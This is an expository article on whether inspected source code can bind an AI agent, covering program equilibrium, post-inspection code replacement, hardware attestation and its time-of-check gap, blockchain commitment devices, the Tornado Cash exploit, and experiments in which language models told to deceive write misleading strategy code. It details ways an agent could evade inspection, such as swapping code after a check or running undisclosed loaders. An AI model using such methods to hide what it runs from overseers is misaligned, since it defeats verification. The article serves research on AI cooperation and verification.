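# Self-modification and code replacement after a commitment has been inspected

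## How inspected code can differ from the code that acts

An agent that wants another party's trust can hand over its source code, and the other party can read the code to work out what the agent will do in future situations. Game theorists have studied this possibility since the 1980s, first as a puzzle about rational players and later as a model of software that trades, bids or negotiates for its owner. If the code is good evidence of the agent's future behaviour, the agent has made a credible commitment, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the hazards of interacting AI systems, defines as one that other actors believe the agent will keep.

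Inspection is vulnerable to changes made between the time an agent's code is read and the time the agent acts. In that interval, the agent can rewrite itself, its developer can retrain it, or it can pass control to another program. An agent's disclosed code is the program it shows to another party, and its acting code is the program that produces its choice. A replacement is any change in the interval that makes the acting code differ from the disclosed code.

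Writers on the subject disagree about what could make disclosed code binding. Some want an outside mechanism that holds the code fixed. Others have the agent rewrite itself in advance, look for a decision procedure that an agent would keep even if it were free to change it (a property called reflective stability), or have the two parties build a shared successor while watching each other. They are all trying to close the gap between the code that was inspected and the code that acts, which is easiest to see in a game with two players and two moves.

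### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player either cooperates or defects, and neither sees the other's choice first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

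Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Both would do better with 2 each, but neither has a way to reach that outcome in a single round.

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. The programs receive one another's source code as input and then pick the moves. The idea has several inventors. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit it to a 1988 article by Howard, while Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, also cite a 1984 paper by McAfee. The standard formal treatment is Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which builds on John von Neumann's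 observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers must each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Each would like to use the other's space but would rather keep their own closed.

Both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Critch calls this program IsMeBot. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, calls it CliqueBot and requires the two texts to match byte for byte. When two copies meet, both cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the comparison fails, the copy-matching program defects, and that player gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair of programs is a Nash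 equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium.

The method can also sustain unequal outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this type can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee if the others tried to minimize the player's payoff. In the interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, who works on program games at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a bargain in which one side always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs above, the constant cooperator averages 1.2 and the other side 2.4. The bargain holds because the constant cooperator would get only 1 if the texts did not match.

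Copy-matching is also brittle. Two programs that would otherwise cooperate will defect against each other if one has an extra space or a harmless comment, or has been translated from Python into C++. Later researchers responded with programs that tolerate such differences because they search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. This changes which programs count as acceptable, but it doesn't address whether the program that passed the test is the one that later moves. The theory treats them as the same program by definition.

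Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give a recent statement of the definitions. They write run(π₁‖π₂) for the action that program π₁ produces when it receives program π₂ as input. The outcome of the game is then

outcome(π₁, π₂) = ( run(π₁‖π₂), run(π₂‖π₁) ),

and each player's payoff is the payoff of that pair of actions in the underlying game. The symbol π₁ occurs twice on the right-hand side. In the first term it stands for the program that acts, and in the second for the text that the opponent reads. Since one symbol fills both places, the disclosed code and the acting code cannot come apart. The test for equilibrium does let a player consider a different program π₁′, but the switch happens in both places at once, so the opponent reads the new program too. Changing the program that acts while leaving the text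 that the opponent reads is not a move in this game.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, treat an agent and its source text as two objects, written agent and agent.source, and obtain the outcome by running each agent on the other's source text. The notation does not guarantee that the two objects agree. They assume that agent.source holds a valid copy, which is reasonable for their purpose because they study what transparent agents would do rather than how agents become transparent.

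In Tennenholtz's version, the assumption has a physical counterpart, a shared computer that runs the programs the players submit. This closes only part of the gap. Tennenholtz remarks that the computer need not have authority to carry out the moves the programs select, and he assumes, as game theorists usually do, that those moves take place. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes a modern version in which language models write strategies in Python and exchange them, and the submitted programs then play the game. The model that wrote a program may be impossible to read, but this does no harm within the game because the program makes the move.

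Outside such arrangements, the assumption needs some other justification. Oesterheld gives Filan the example of a charity that publishes the code of the AI system it uses to decide how much to donate to other charities. A second charity could read the code and set its own donations accordingly. But the first charity still owns its servers and can later run different code. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) note that the approach is known to run into trouble when code "can be modified after inspection" or when a reader cannot inspect all of it.

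### Adding the missing move

The game needs one more step to represent the charity's position. Its four steps are:

1. Each party discloses a program.
2. Each party reads the other's program, and the disclosed programs settle on their responses.
3. Each party may replace its own program, unseen by the other.
4. The programs now in place act.

Replacing a program makes the inspected code differ from the code that acts only if the replacement happens after the inspection. If the inspection came after the last chance to replace a program, the game would be the same as Tennenholtz's, and a party that swapped its program would just have submitted a different one.

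Using the payoffs above, suppose parties A and B both disclose the copy-matching program. Each reads the other's text, the texts match, and both programs are set to cooperate. At the third step, A considers swapping in a program that always defects. If B's acting code cooperates, A gets 3 instead of 2. If B has made the same swap, A gets 1 instead of 0. The swap gains A 1 in both cases, and B cannot respond because it has already finished reading.

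Let c be the cost of a replacement. If c is below 1, A makes the swap, and B, facing the same payoffs, does too. Each ends with 1 − c, which for any positive cost is worse than the 1 they would have had without exchanging code. Parties who foresee this will treat a matching text as worthless and defect from the start. If c is above 1, the swap costs more than it gains, and both keep their 2. The risk of a fine can also supply this cost. A fine of 5 with a one-in-four chance of discovery has an expected cost of 1.25, which is enough to prevent the swap here, while a one-in-six chance lowers that to about 0.83, which is too little.

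So whether the deal holds depends on how hard it is to replace the code, not on how well A and B inspected each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues define a condition, undetectable deviations, that comes close to describing this problem. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program the player might submit, any information that program might receive and any action the player might want, some other program would take that action and look the same to the opponent. The opponent they have in mind sees little and may know only which model family a program belongs to. If the code is easy to replace after inspection, an opponent who saw it perfectly is in the same position, because the inspection took place before the change.

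Possible code replacement can be nearly as damaging as certain replacement. Suppose A has locked its code, while B has a probability q of being able to replace its own code undetected and with no loss of payoff. B will replace its code if it can, because doing so raises its payoff by 1. If A accepts the deal, it gets 2 with probability 1 − q and 0 with probability q, so its expected payoff is 2(1 − q). If A refuses the deal and defects openly, it gets 1. The deal is therefore worth taking for A only if 2(1 − q) is at least 1, which means q can be at most 1/2.

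The limit of one half depends on these payoffs. If R is the payoff of mutual cooperation, P that of mutual defection and S that of cooperating alone, the limit on q is (R − P)/(R − S). In the version of the dilemma that Oesterheld describes to Filan, each player chooses between getting 1 for themselves and giving 3 to the other player, so R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the limit rises to 2/3. A party can tolerate more doubt about the other side's code when it has more to gain from cooperation.

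As long as A accepts the deal, B expects 2(1 − q) + 3q, or 2 + q, so B profits from being free to make the swap. At q = 1/2, B expects 2.5. If A puts the chance of a swap any higher, A refuses and B gets only 1. A's decision depends on its own estimate, so a B with no intention or means of replacing anything still loses the deal if A puts the chance at 0.6 and B has no way to correct it. An honest party therefore has a reason to want to be unable to replace its code, and to want the other party to be able to see this.

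### The objection that the code already commits the agent

Some decision theorists would deny that the third step adds anything. On their view, an agent rewrites itself only because its program, running on some input, produced the rewriting, so the rewriting is one more output of the code that the other party inspected. A reader who fully understood the code would have foreseen the rewriting and declined to trust the agent, so an inspection that misses a later rewriting was incomplete.

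In 2010, commenters on the forum Less Wrong disagreed about whether an agent can change its own source code. They were discussing *The Blackmail Equation*, a post in which a baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him, and the two can read each other's source code. One commenter held that it makes no sense to speak of the baron committing himself at a particular moment: "you can't influence your source code, only carry out what the code states". Another replied that the baron can of course edit the text file, recompile it and run the new version, and that he will do so if his present code treats such editing as a suitable response to the situation.

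The reply makes the editing depend on the present code, which is a bigger concession than it seems. The commenters partly agreed: which algorithm the baron runs at ten in the morning and which he runs at eleven are separate facts, and a decision at half past ten can explain why they differ without changing either. They still disagreed about which fact the countess should care about. One side was interested in the original program, because it contains the whole strategy, including later edits, while the other was interested in what runs afterwards.

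Whether the countess's secret is kept depends on the program that runs at eleven. The ten o'clock program matters to her as evidence about the later one, but only to the extent that she can infer the later program from it.

Critch makes a related argument about programs that cooperate when they find a proof that the opponent cooperates. If two such programs run on computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment, neither move can reach the other room in time to affect the other program's choice. Critch argues that it is still logically impossible for one to defect while the other cooperates, because each cooperates only if it has proved that the other does, and a sound proof system does not prove falsehoods. A program gains the other's cooperation when its code is read, before it acts, and it must then cooperate. This argument holds only if the program that runs is the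 one that was read. If somebody has since replaced that program, the proof is still correct about the original but does not apply to the replacement.

When is the objection right, then? Take an agent that consists entirely of its disclosed program. It runs on a machine that does nothing else, receives no input during the interval, and sits where nobody can reach it. Its acting code is then a function of its disclosed code alone, and a reader with enough time could compute it. For the copy-matching program the computation is trivial. Its text contains a comparison and two possible moves, with no instruction to overwrite anything. A program with an extra line that says "after the reading, become a program that defects" has a different text, and the comparison rejects it. In this closed case the objection succeeds completely, and the third step of the game is idle. (For large programs the computation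 may be out of anyone's reach, which is a difficulty of its own.)

Each condition of the closed case can fail, and the failures give the cases in which a replacement can still surprise a careful reader.

The agent may have disclosed only part of itself. It may also include a compiler, a scheduler that decides which file to load, a second process, or another copy on a different machine. A small script that loads a different file at noon would not appear in the text that the parties compared. Evidence that the disclosed program is running helps little, because it does not show that nothing else is running. One proposal is to make the agent use its spare computing power on a task that is hard to do but easy to check, leaving none for hidden work. The examiner would need to know how much computing power the agent has, and an agent with a faster method for the task than the examiner expects would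 still have some left over.

The rewriting may depend on inputs that arrive after the inspection. Company bylaws, which Critch and colleagues treat as a kind of source code that other companies can read, normally contain a procedure for their own amendment. A reader of the bylaws learns that a vote of the right size can change any clause, but not how the vote will go. The same holds for a program with a rule for adopting improvements, and for any agent that learns, since such systems blur the line between program and data. (A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* noted that the baron's code changes in some sense whenever he learns anything.) Inspection still shows the reader that the danger depends on a particular input, whose probability the reader can try to estimate. If the triggering input has a 30 per cent chance of arriving, and B defects when it does, the locked party in the earlier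 example expects 1.4 and should accept.

An owner, a developer, a hosting company or a thief can rewrite the agent even if nothing in its code would have led to the change. The objection does not apply in this case, because the cause of the change lies outside what the reader inspected. The change can occur even if the code was disclosed completely and honestly and the reader understood it perfectly.

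A 2023 online discussion about AI systems exchanging source code asked how a running system could show another system what code it is running now, and how it could show that the contents of its processor's memory will not be replaced later. There was at least the outline of an answer to the first question: attach a debugger, copy the memory, work backwards from the machine code and prove what can be proved about it. This would be hard, and the system would have to stay unchanged during the examination, which a program spread over many machines may be unable to do. A better copy of the memory would not answer the second question, because a copy describes only one moment. The examiner would also need to know what else can write to that memory, what the agent will receive in the meantime and who has physical access to the machine.

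### Four kinds of replacement

The word "rewriting" covers several events that differ in who acts and in what becomes of the disclosed code.

Self-rewriting, in which an agent edits its own program, is now ordinary engineering. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes research systems that test their current version on benchmark tasks, then write and install improvements to themselves. It also notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has substantially written its own later versions, with human review. The objection above fits self-rewriting best, because an inspector can read the code that does the rewriting. But it fits only loosely, because what these systems become depends on benchmark scores that don't exist at the time of inspection and, where people review the changes, on the reviewers.

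Retraining changes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine most of its behaviour, but it can leave the few hundred lines of ordinary code that load and run the model unchanged. Two parties who compared only those lines would find that they matched both before and after the retraining, so a useful comparison has to include the weights. The developer normally does the retraining, and the agent's own decision procedure may play no part in it.

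Substitution leaves the disclosed program unaltered and runs a different one in its place, as the charity does when it publishes one program and deploys another. An examiner who rechecked the published file would find no changes. Substitution is probably the kind that takes the least effort, often just changing which file a server loads, so it is the most likely to fall under the threshold of 1 in the example.

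In a handover, the agent builds or appoints a successor and gives it control of the accounts, machines or negotiations that the deal was about. The original agent may keep running with its code intact, and it would still cooperate if asked to choose, but the successor now makes the choice. A commitment that covers only the agent's own moves does not bind the successor. To prevent this, the disclosed code would have to restrict what the agent may build and to whom it may give its resources, and the other party would have to check those restrictions along with the rest of the code.

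## The view that an outside mechanism must hold the code fixed

In the four-step game, A and B keep their deal as long as replacing a program loses more than the 1 it gains. One answer to changeable code is therefore to increase that loss. Defenders of an outside lock add that an agent cannot do this alone. An agent that can install a restriction on itself can usually remove it the same way, and by the third step it has as much reason to do so as it would have had to defect without the restriction. Whatever deters removal must therefore be something the agent cannot change, such as hardware it does not control, a contract that other people enforce, or somebody who profits from holding it to its word.

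### Binding oneself through a third party

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out this argument for human negotiators decades before anyone wrote about program games. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described tactics that rest on a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

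Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but announcing that limit achieves little, because he would still gain by buying at $19,000. In Schelling's example, the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so he would walk away. Any forfeit above $4,000 has this effect. Once the seller has seen the bet, she can take $16,000 or keep the house.

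The tactic works only if the buyer cannot withdraw from the bet and the seller can see that he cannot. If the seller does not know about the commitment, the buyer gives up his flexibility and gains nothing.

Schelling also saw how the seller could get around this commitment. She can find the third party and offer a modest sum for cancelling the bet, adding that she will otherwise sell at $16,000. The third party would then collect nothing, and so does better to accept the offer. Whoever would receive a forfeit can waive it, so it matters who can release the promisor and what they would want in return. Betting with many people at once makes the seller's task harder, since she would have to bring them all into the negotiation. Schelling also imagined institutions that would hold such claims as a business and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

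Schelling's buyer makes an unconditional promise, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma A needs a commitment that depends on B's. If A bound itself to cooperate whatever happened, B would defect and A would get 0.

### Commitments that depend on each other

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a general model of such commitments. Each player picks a commitment device with a response function that assigns one move to every device the opponent might pick. The outcome is the pair of moves the two devices make in response to each other.

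A device must respond to the opponent's device rather than to the move it produces, or the outcome may not exist. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, each price has to be $50 below the other, which is impossible. The shops can avoid this by each tying its price to the text of the other's advertisement, because both texts are complete before either shop works out a price.

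Their example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. Lawyers know one another's type. With the payoffs used so far, each spouse gets 2 when both hire flexible lawyers. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer, or dismisses the lawyer and fights alone, gets 1. Both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is therefore an equilibrium, even though hiring a lawyer is voluntary.

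Kalai and colleagues prove that for every finite two-player game there is one set of voluntary devices whose equilibria yield every feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only payoffs that the players can reach by randomizing independently. Suppose two rivals average 2 each if both fight and get nothing if both give way, while if only one gives way, it gets 0 and the other gets 10. If they randomize independently, they can average at most 3⅛ each, because they sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. If a shared coin flip decides who gives way, they average 5 each. The devices can produce this flip without an umpire. Each player submits a random number between 0 and 1, and the devices use the fractional part of the sum. If one player chooses at random, the result is random whatever the other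 submits.

The theorem assumes that players have locks on their commitments and shows how much they could achieve with them. In the model, a spouse cannot hire a flexible lawyer, wait until the other side's lawyer has noted this, and then send a tough one to the hearing. Kalai and colleagues say they are mapping mathematical possibilities, and they leave open whether an outside body builds the devices or the players make their own. Hardware and blockchains are two attempts to supply the locks. For each, the other party needs to know exactly what stays fixed and for how long.

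### Signed reports from hardware

Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a distant party which program it has loaded. In the standard vocabulary, set out in *RFC 9334*, an Attester produces Evidence about itself, a Verifier appraises the Evidence, and a Relying Party uses the result to decide whether to deal with the Attester. A bank's computer, for example, might refuse to transact with a system that is not known to be in a good state.

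Suppose the charity from the previous section wants to prove that its server runs the donation program it published. The procedure has four steps:

1. The second charity, or a verifier working for it, sends the server a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The server's processor computes a hash of the program and its configuration. The hash is a short string that would almost certainly come out different if anybody had changed a single character. Engineers call it the measurement.
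3. The processor signs the measurement together with the nonce, using a key that ordinary software on the machine cannot read. Certificates from the manufacturer vouch for the key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with the hash of the published program.

If the hardware is sound, the charity can no longer publish one program and start another without detection. Cloud providers offer trusted execution environments, which are regions of a computer that the processor isolates even from the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the report on such an environment covers its *initial* code and configuration. The report therefore does not establish what code the machine runs later.

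Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, illustrate it with meters that record a city's energy consumption. An attacker loads software that reports false readings, lets it run for most of the billing period, and restores the original program just before the scheduled check. An unannounced check may not help, because the malicious software can monitor the network for the request and erase itself when it detects one.

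*Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, names nonces, which are numbers used only once, as the usual countermeasure against replayed reports. A cheat can't record a good report and send it again later, because the old report would contain the wrong number. Nonces don't protect against a program that changes between an honest report and the next one.

One could check more often. Keylime, an attestation framework, repeats the check every two seconds by default. *ESAU* (2026), which presents a protocol for large groups of connected devices, uses an interval of 30 minutes to an hour and reports finding no practical standard for choosing it.

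Suppose that in the four-step game A needs the substitute program for only half a second and cannot predict the checks. If the checks come every two seconds, A has a one-in-four chance of being caught, and a fine of 5 is enough to deter it, as before. If they come every half hour, the chance falls to 1 in 3,600, and the fine would have to exceed 3,600. If A can predict the checks, no fine is large enough.

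Checking often enough to catch everything takes up much of a small machine's processing time. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon assume that the fastest malicious program needs a million processor cycles to load itself, do its work and disappear. Measuring just 4 kilobytes of memory takes 3.6 million cycles, about half a second on a typical cheap chip. To leave the program too little time to run between measurements, the chip would have to spend almost 80 per cent of its time measuring itself.

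Their own remedy records changes instead of looking for them. They add a small circuit that monitors every attempt to write to the program memory. When a write occurs, the circuit stores the time in a location that no software can alter. The chip measures and signs the region containing this location, so nobody can forge the time without invalidating the report. The verifier picks a starting time t₀ and accepts the report only if the program is the expected one and the last change came before t₀. If t₀ is the moment of the original inspection, the report shows the other party whether the program is still the code they read.

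A second version works without a clock. After any change, the circuit stores the nonce from the verifier's next authenticated request. If a later report still contains that nonce, the program has not changed since that request.

The circuits add little hardware. Compared with the unmodified processor, the version with a clock needs 1.4 per cent more logic and 1.4 per cent more registers, and the version without one needs 3.8 per cent more logic and 4.8 per cent more registers. Checks are also faster if the program has not changed since the last full measurement, because the chip only has to sign the 32 bytes that record the latest change. This takes about a tenth of the time needed for 4 kilobytes.

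De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon stress that attestation detects changes but does not prevent them, so a verifier learns how long the code has been unchanged, but not how long it will stay that way. That may be enough for A and B if they check again after the act and can punish any change they find. If discovery is certain, any fine above 1 deters the swap. Storing the program in read-only memory would prevent all changes, including legitimate updates.

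The results apply to chips with a few kilobytes of memory and to attackers who don't tamper with the hardware. The circuit also monitors only program memory. An ordinary computer handles an AI model's weights as data, so a comparable circuit for AI systems would have to monitor the weights as well.

Server hardware comes closer to this. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes registers in Intel's version that record components loaded after start-up. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that an engineer can extend the initial measurement in a chain on AMD's version. The measured kernel (the core of the operating system) records a hash covering the whole file system, and another component checks each block against that hash. If the model's weights are stored there, a retrained model fails the check. The machine can also seal a cryptographic key so that it is available only while the system is in the expected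 state.

Sealed keys protect against code replacement better than reports do. If B accepts only messages signed with the sealed key, a replacement program can't act in A's name, and B doesn't need to detect the replacement. B must still check that it is talking to the machine described in the report. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) treats this as a separate task, because a report establishes the properties of an environment but does not by itself show that the same environment is at the other end of the connection.

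Computing overhead is no longer much of an obstacle on servers. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that its system for running AI models on protected processors and graphics chips added about 1 per cent to the time that attestation already took. That figure covers producing and checking a report, and does not measure how long the report stays true.

The larger doubt concerns who has physical control of the machine. AMD designed its system for customers who rent computers and distrust the owner's software. It does not protect against an owner who opens the case and attacks the chip, and customers must also trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and handling of keys. If the charity keeps the server in its own basement, it has physical access to the lock that is supposed to bind it. Renting from a cloud company helps, but adds a third party of the kind Schelling worried about. And no lock of this sort can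 make the program run. The charity can always switch the server off, which amounts to defection if the deal required it to pay.

### Contracts on a blockchain

A blockchain can deal with the failure to pay, because it can hold the money. It is a ledger that many computers maintain together. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for this purpose, people can also store programs on the ledger, called smart contracts. Every participating computer runs the contract's code and gets the same result, so a party that deposits money in a contract cannot prevent the payout by unplugging its own machine.

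This also provides the fine that retrospective attestation needs. A could deposit 2 in a contract that takes the deposit if a signed report shows that A's code changed after the inspection. A would then gain 1 from a swap but lose 2. The contract could even destroy the deposit, so there would be no recipient whom A might persuade to waive the fine.

In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers studying cooperation between AI systems have taken credible commitment for granted and should study it on blockchains, where people attack commitments for real money. They distinguish two ways of ensuring that an agent keeps its commitments.

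The agent can attach a cryptographic proof to each output, showing that the promised program produced it. The code therefore cannot be swapped undetected after inspection, because the proof covers the computation that produced the output. In 2023, running a model about the size of GPT-2 with such a proof took 10 to 20 times as long as running it without one. Most real systems therefore relied on monitoring and penalties, which take little computation but fail when cheating occasionally brings enormous gains. A deposit of 2 stops a swap that gains 1, but not the rare one that gains 100. Sun and colleagues mention a $20 million loss from incidents in which somebody exploited such an imbalance.

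The people who operate a commitment device can also exploit it. On a blockchain, the operators who arrange transactions into blocks see other people's orders before these take effect, and can insert their own just before or after. Similarly, an agent that doesn't want to publish its parameters might let a mediator vouch for them. The agent could then bribe the mediator to vouch for false ones, at little risk to the mediator, since no single agent could prove the cheating. The mediator resembles Schelling's third party, except that here the promisor pays for the release.

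Whether a contract's code stays fixed depends on how its developers built it. By default, nobody can edit the code of an Ethereum contract. Because this would prevent them from fixing bugs, many developers split the contract in two. Users interact with a front contract, called a proxy, which stores the address of a second contract and runs the code at that address. To upgrade the system, an administrator changes the stored address. Neither contract's own code has changed, but the same proxy now runs different code.

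A reader of an upgradeable contract therefore has to find out who can change the address and how quickly. Some developers build in a waiting period between announcing an upgrade and making it. If the waiting period is a week and the deal takes two days, the contract is effectively fixed for that deal, as long as no upgrade is already under way and nobody can bypass the delay.

#### Tornado Cash, May 2023

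An attack on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency deposits to hide where they came from, shows how approved code can change at an unchanged address. The service's token holders governed it by vote. Each proposal was a contract, and once voters approved it, the governance contract ran the proposal's code with full access to the governance contract's records, including how many votes each holder had.

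The attacker submitted a proposal and said it used the same logic as one that had already passed, but it also contained a function that let the attacker destroy the proposal's contract. After voters approved the proposal, the attacker destroyed that contract and put different code at the same address. The governance contract had stored the proposal's address, not a hash of its code, so on 20 May 2023 it ran the new code. This gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, against roughly 700,000 legitimate ones.

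To put new code at an old address, the attacker used both of the ways Ethereum can compute a new contract's address. One uses the creator's address and a counter of how many contracts that creator has made. The other uses the creator's address, a number the creator chooses and the code used to create the contract. The attacker used a chosen number to make a factory contract, and the factory used its counter to make the proposal. Destroying both contracts reset the factory's counter. The attacker then recreated the factory at its old address, and the first contract it made had the same address as the old proposal but different code.

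This is the four-step game with voters as the readers. They inspected a text, the author replaced it, and the replacement ran. A careful voter could have noticed the self-destruct function, which supports the objection that a complete inspection reveals the possibility of later rewriting. But the voter could not have read the code that ran, because nothing in the proposal determined it. The governance contract could easily have locked the code by storing a hash of the approved version and checking it before running anything. The attacker could not empty the service's main deposit pools, whose contracts had no provision for upgrades.

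Ethereum closed this route in March 2024. The self-destruct instruction now deletes a contract's code only if it runs in the same transaction that created the contract, so no one can delete a proposal during several days of voting and redeploy it with different code. Proxies still work as before because they never relied on deletion.

#### The DAO, 2016

The people who run a blockchain can also change what the code has already done. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a contract on Ethereum and had raised about $150 million. Its withdrawal function sent money out before updating the account balance. In June 2016 an attacker drained around $50 million by calling the function repeatedly before the balance updated.

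The contract ran as written, no code had been replaced, and anyone could have read it beforehand. The following month, most of Ethereum's participants adopted new software that moved the money to a contract from which the investors could recover it. A minority kept using the old ledger, which survives as Ethereum Classic.

The case shows that a blockchain's lock lasts only as long as the participants agree to maintain it. But overriding the outcome took a very large loss, weeks of public argument and a permanent split. Two parties to a small deal could hardly bring that about, so the lock is probably firmer for them than it was for the DAO. It is weakest for agreements so large, or so widely resented, that the whole community takes an interest.

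### Programs written by language models

Researchers have tested program games in which language models write the programs. The results are evidence about whether such agents can use disclosed code, and the experimental designs show how much the experimenters' own software does to keep that code fixed.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand strategic code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models to predict from the source code whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time with the class names masked, and 84.2 per cent after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code. The models evidently followed the logic rather than just recognizing familiar labels.

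They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 play each other over ten meta-rounds. In each meta-round, both copies wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players on a grid can collect their own coins or take the other player's, which lowers the other player's payoff. The researchers told some copies simply to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where this helped.

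The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly used feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead. Even so, they did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types multiply, the plain payoff maximizers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of either honest or deceptive agents could sustain itself.

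The test software passes each program's text to the opponent and then runs the same text. Within a meta-round, nobody can change a program that the opponent has read, so the software holds the code fixed for all ten moves. Between meta-rounds the models may rewrite everything, which creates a small version of the interval. Before writing a new program, a model reads the code its opponent used in the *previous* meta-round, which the opponent can replace at the same time. Only the finished program receives the opponent's current text, when it runs.

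The programs made less and less use of that access, analysing the opponent's code most in the first meta-round and relying mainly on the history of play afterwards. The models that wrote them, however, kept responding to the opponent's earlier code. In later meta-rounds, only 9.9 per cent of their programs showed no link to the opponent's previous one. The models seem to have treated old code as a useful guide to new code even though nothing held it fixed.

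The poor returns to deception should not reassure anyone about replacement, because no agent could show one program and run another. A deceptive agent had to put its trick in the text that the opponent's program would receive.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, independently developed a similar method. They have language models write strategies as readable code because one agent can make little sense of another's neural network weights. At each step, a model improves one agent's program against the fixed code of the others, using scores from play and automatic tests that catch programming errors. The method solved several simple coordination games and a cooperative foraging task on a grid.

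In Lin and colleagues' setup, the opponent's code stays fixed for one step of improvement, then may change in turn. This works for them because their tasks reward agents for working together. Once players in a coordination game have found a good pair of strategies, neither gains by secretly changing its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma a player can gain this way, so success at coordination does not test the problem of code replacement.

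An experiment on binding would have to let each model replace its own program unseen after the programs had read each other. The experimenters would vary the price of replacement. The analysis of the four-step game predicts that cooperation will collapse when this price falls below the gain from defecting. Neither study tests this prediction.

### Trust in the mechanism and in its surroundings

A 2026 online essay on verifying promises that people and AI systems might make to each other offers a way to think about all these locks. Its main claim is that verification moves trust from the promisor to a mechanism and its surroundings, rather than removing the need for it. In the essay's example, a child promises not to play a video game during exams. If the parent locks the console in a safe with a timer, the parent no longer has to rely on the child's willpower, but does have to believe that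 the safe works and that the child won't play at a friend's house.

The essay calls the mechanism the kernel, and it calls everything else that gives the mechanism its meaning the context. People can inspect and test a kernel, and they can check it in several independent ways, as users of the proof-checking language Lean do when they run the same proof through separately written checkers. Some precaution like this is necessary, because a search in 2026 found seven errors in Rocq, another proof checker, each of which let it accept a proof of something false.

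The context is harder to test. Terra, a blockchain currency designed to stay at one dollar, lost its value in 2022 along with the companion token that supported it, and about $45 billion disappeared in under a week. The code worked as specified, but the specification relied on people's continued confidence in the companion token.

The distinction explains why B can still be exposed even when the code is securely locked. A handover to a successor, or a second agent on another machine, defeats the commitment through the context without changing the kernel.

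An outside mechanism does not end the regress, because it consists partly of code that somebody else can replace. A chip maker can update its firmware, and a blockchain's participants can change its rules. But these people may not share the promisor's reasons to cheat, and an outside mechanism is worth having when they have less to gain from changing it than the promisor does. A chip maker gains nothing when one charity cheats another, and would lose customers if it helped. The Tornado Cash attacker, by contrast, wrote the approved code, could replace it, and profited from doing so.

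The earlier limit of 1/2 on A's doubt does not show where further effort would help most. Suppose that B's lock fails with probability k, that the context fails independently with probability x, and that B defects if either happens. The total risk to A is then 1 − (1 − k)(1 − x). If k is 5 per cent and x is 30 per cent, the risk is 33.5 per cent. A perfect lock would lower it only to 30 per cent, while halving the risk from the context would lower it to about 19 per cent. At these figures, A learns more by finding out who else can spend B's money than by examining the chip again.

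## The view that an agent can bind itself by rewriting itself first

In the four-step game, the deal fails because a program can change after the other side has read it. But an agent could also rewrite itself before the other side reads it, while the change can still influence how others treat it. On this view, the agent turns itself into something that will keep the deal and then lets the other party read the result, so it needs no chip maker or blockchain.

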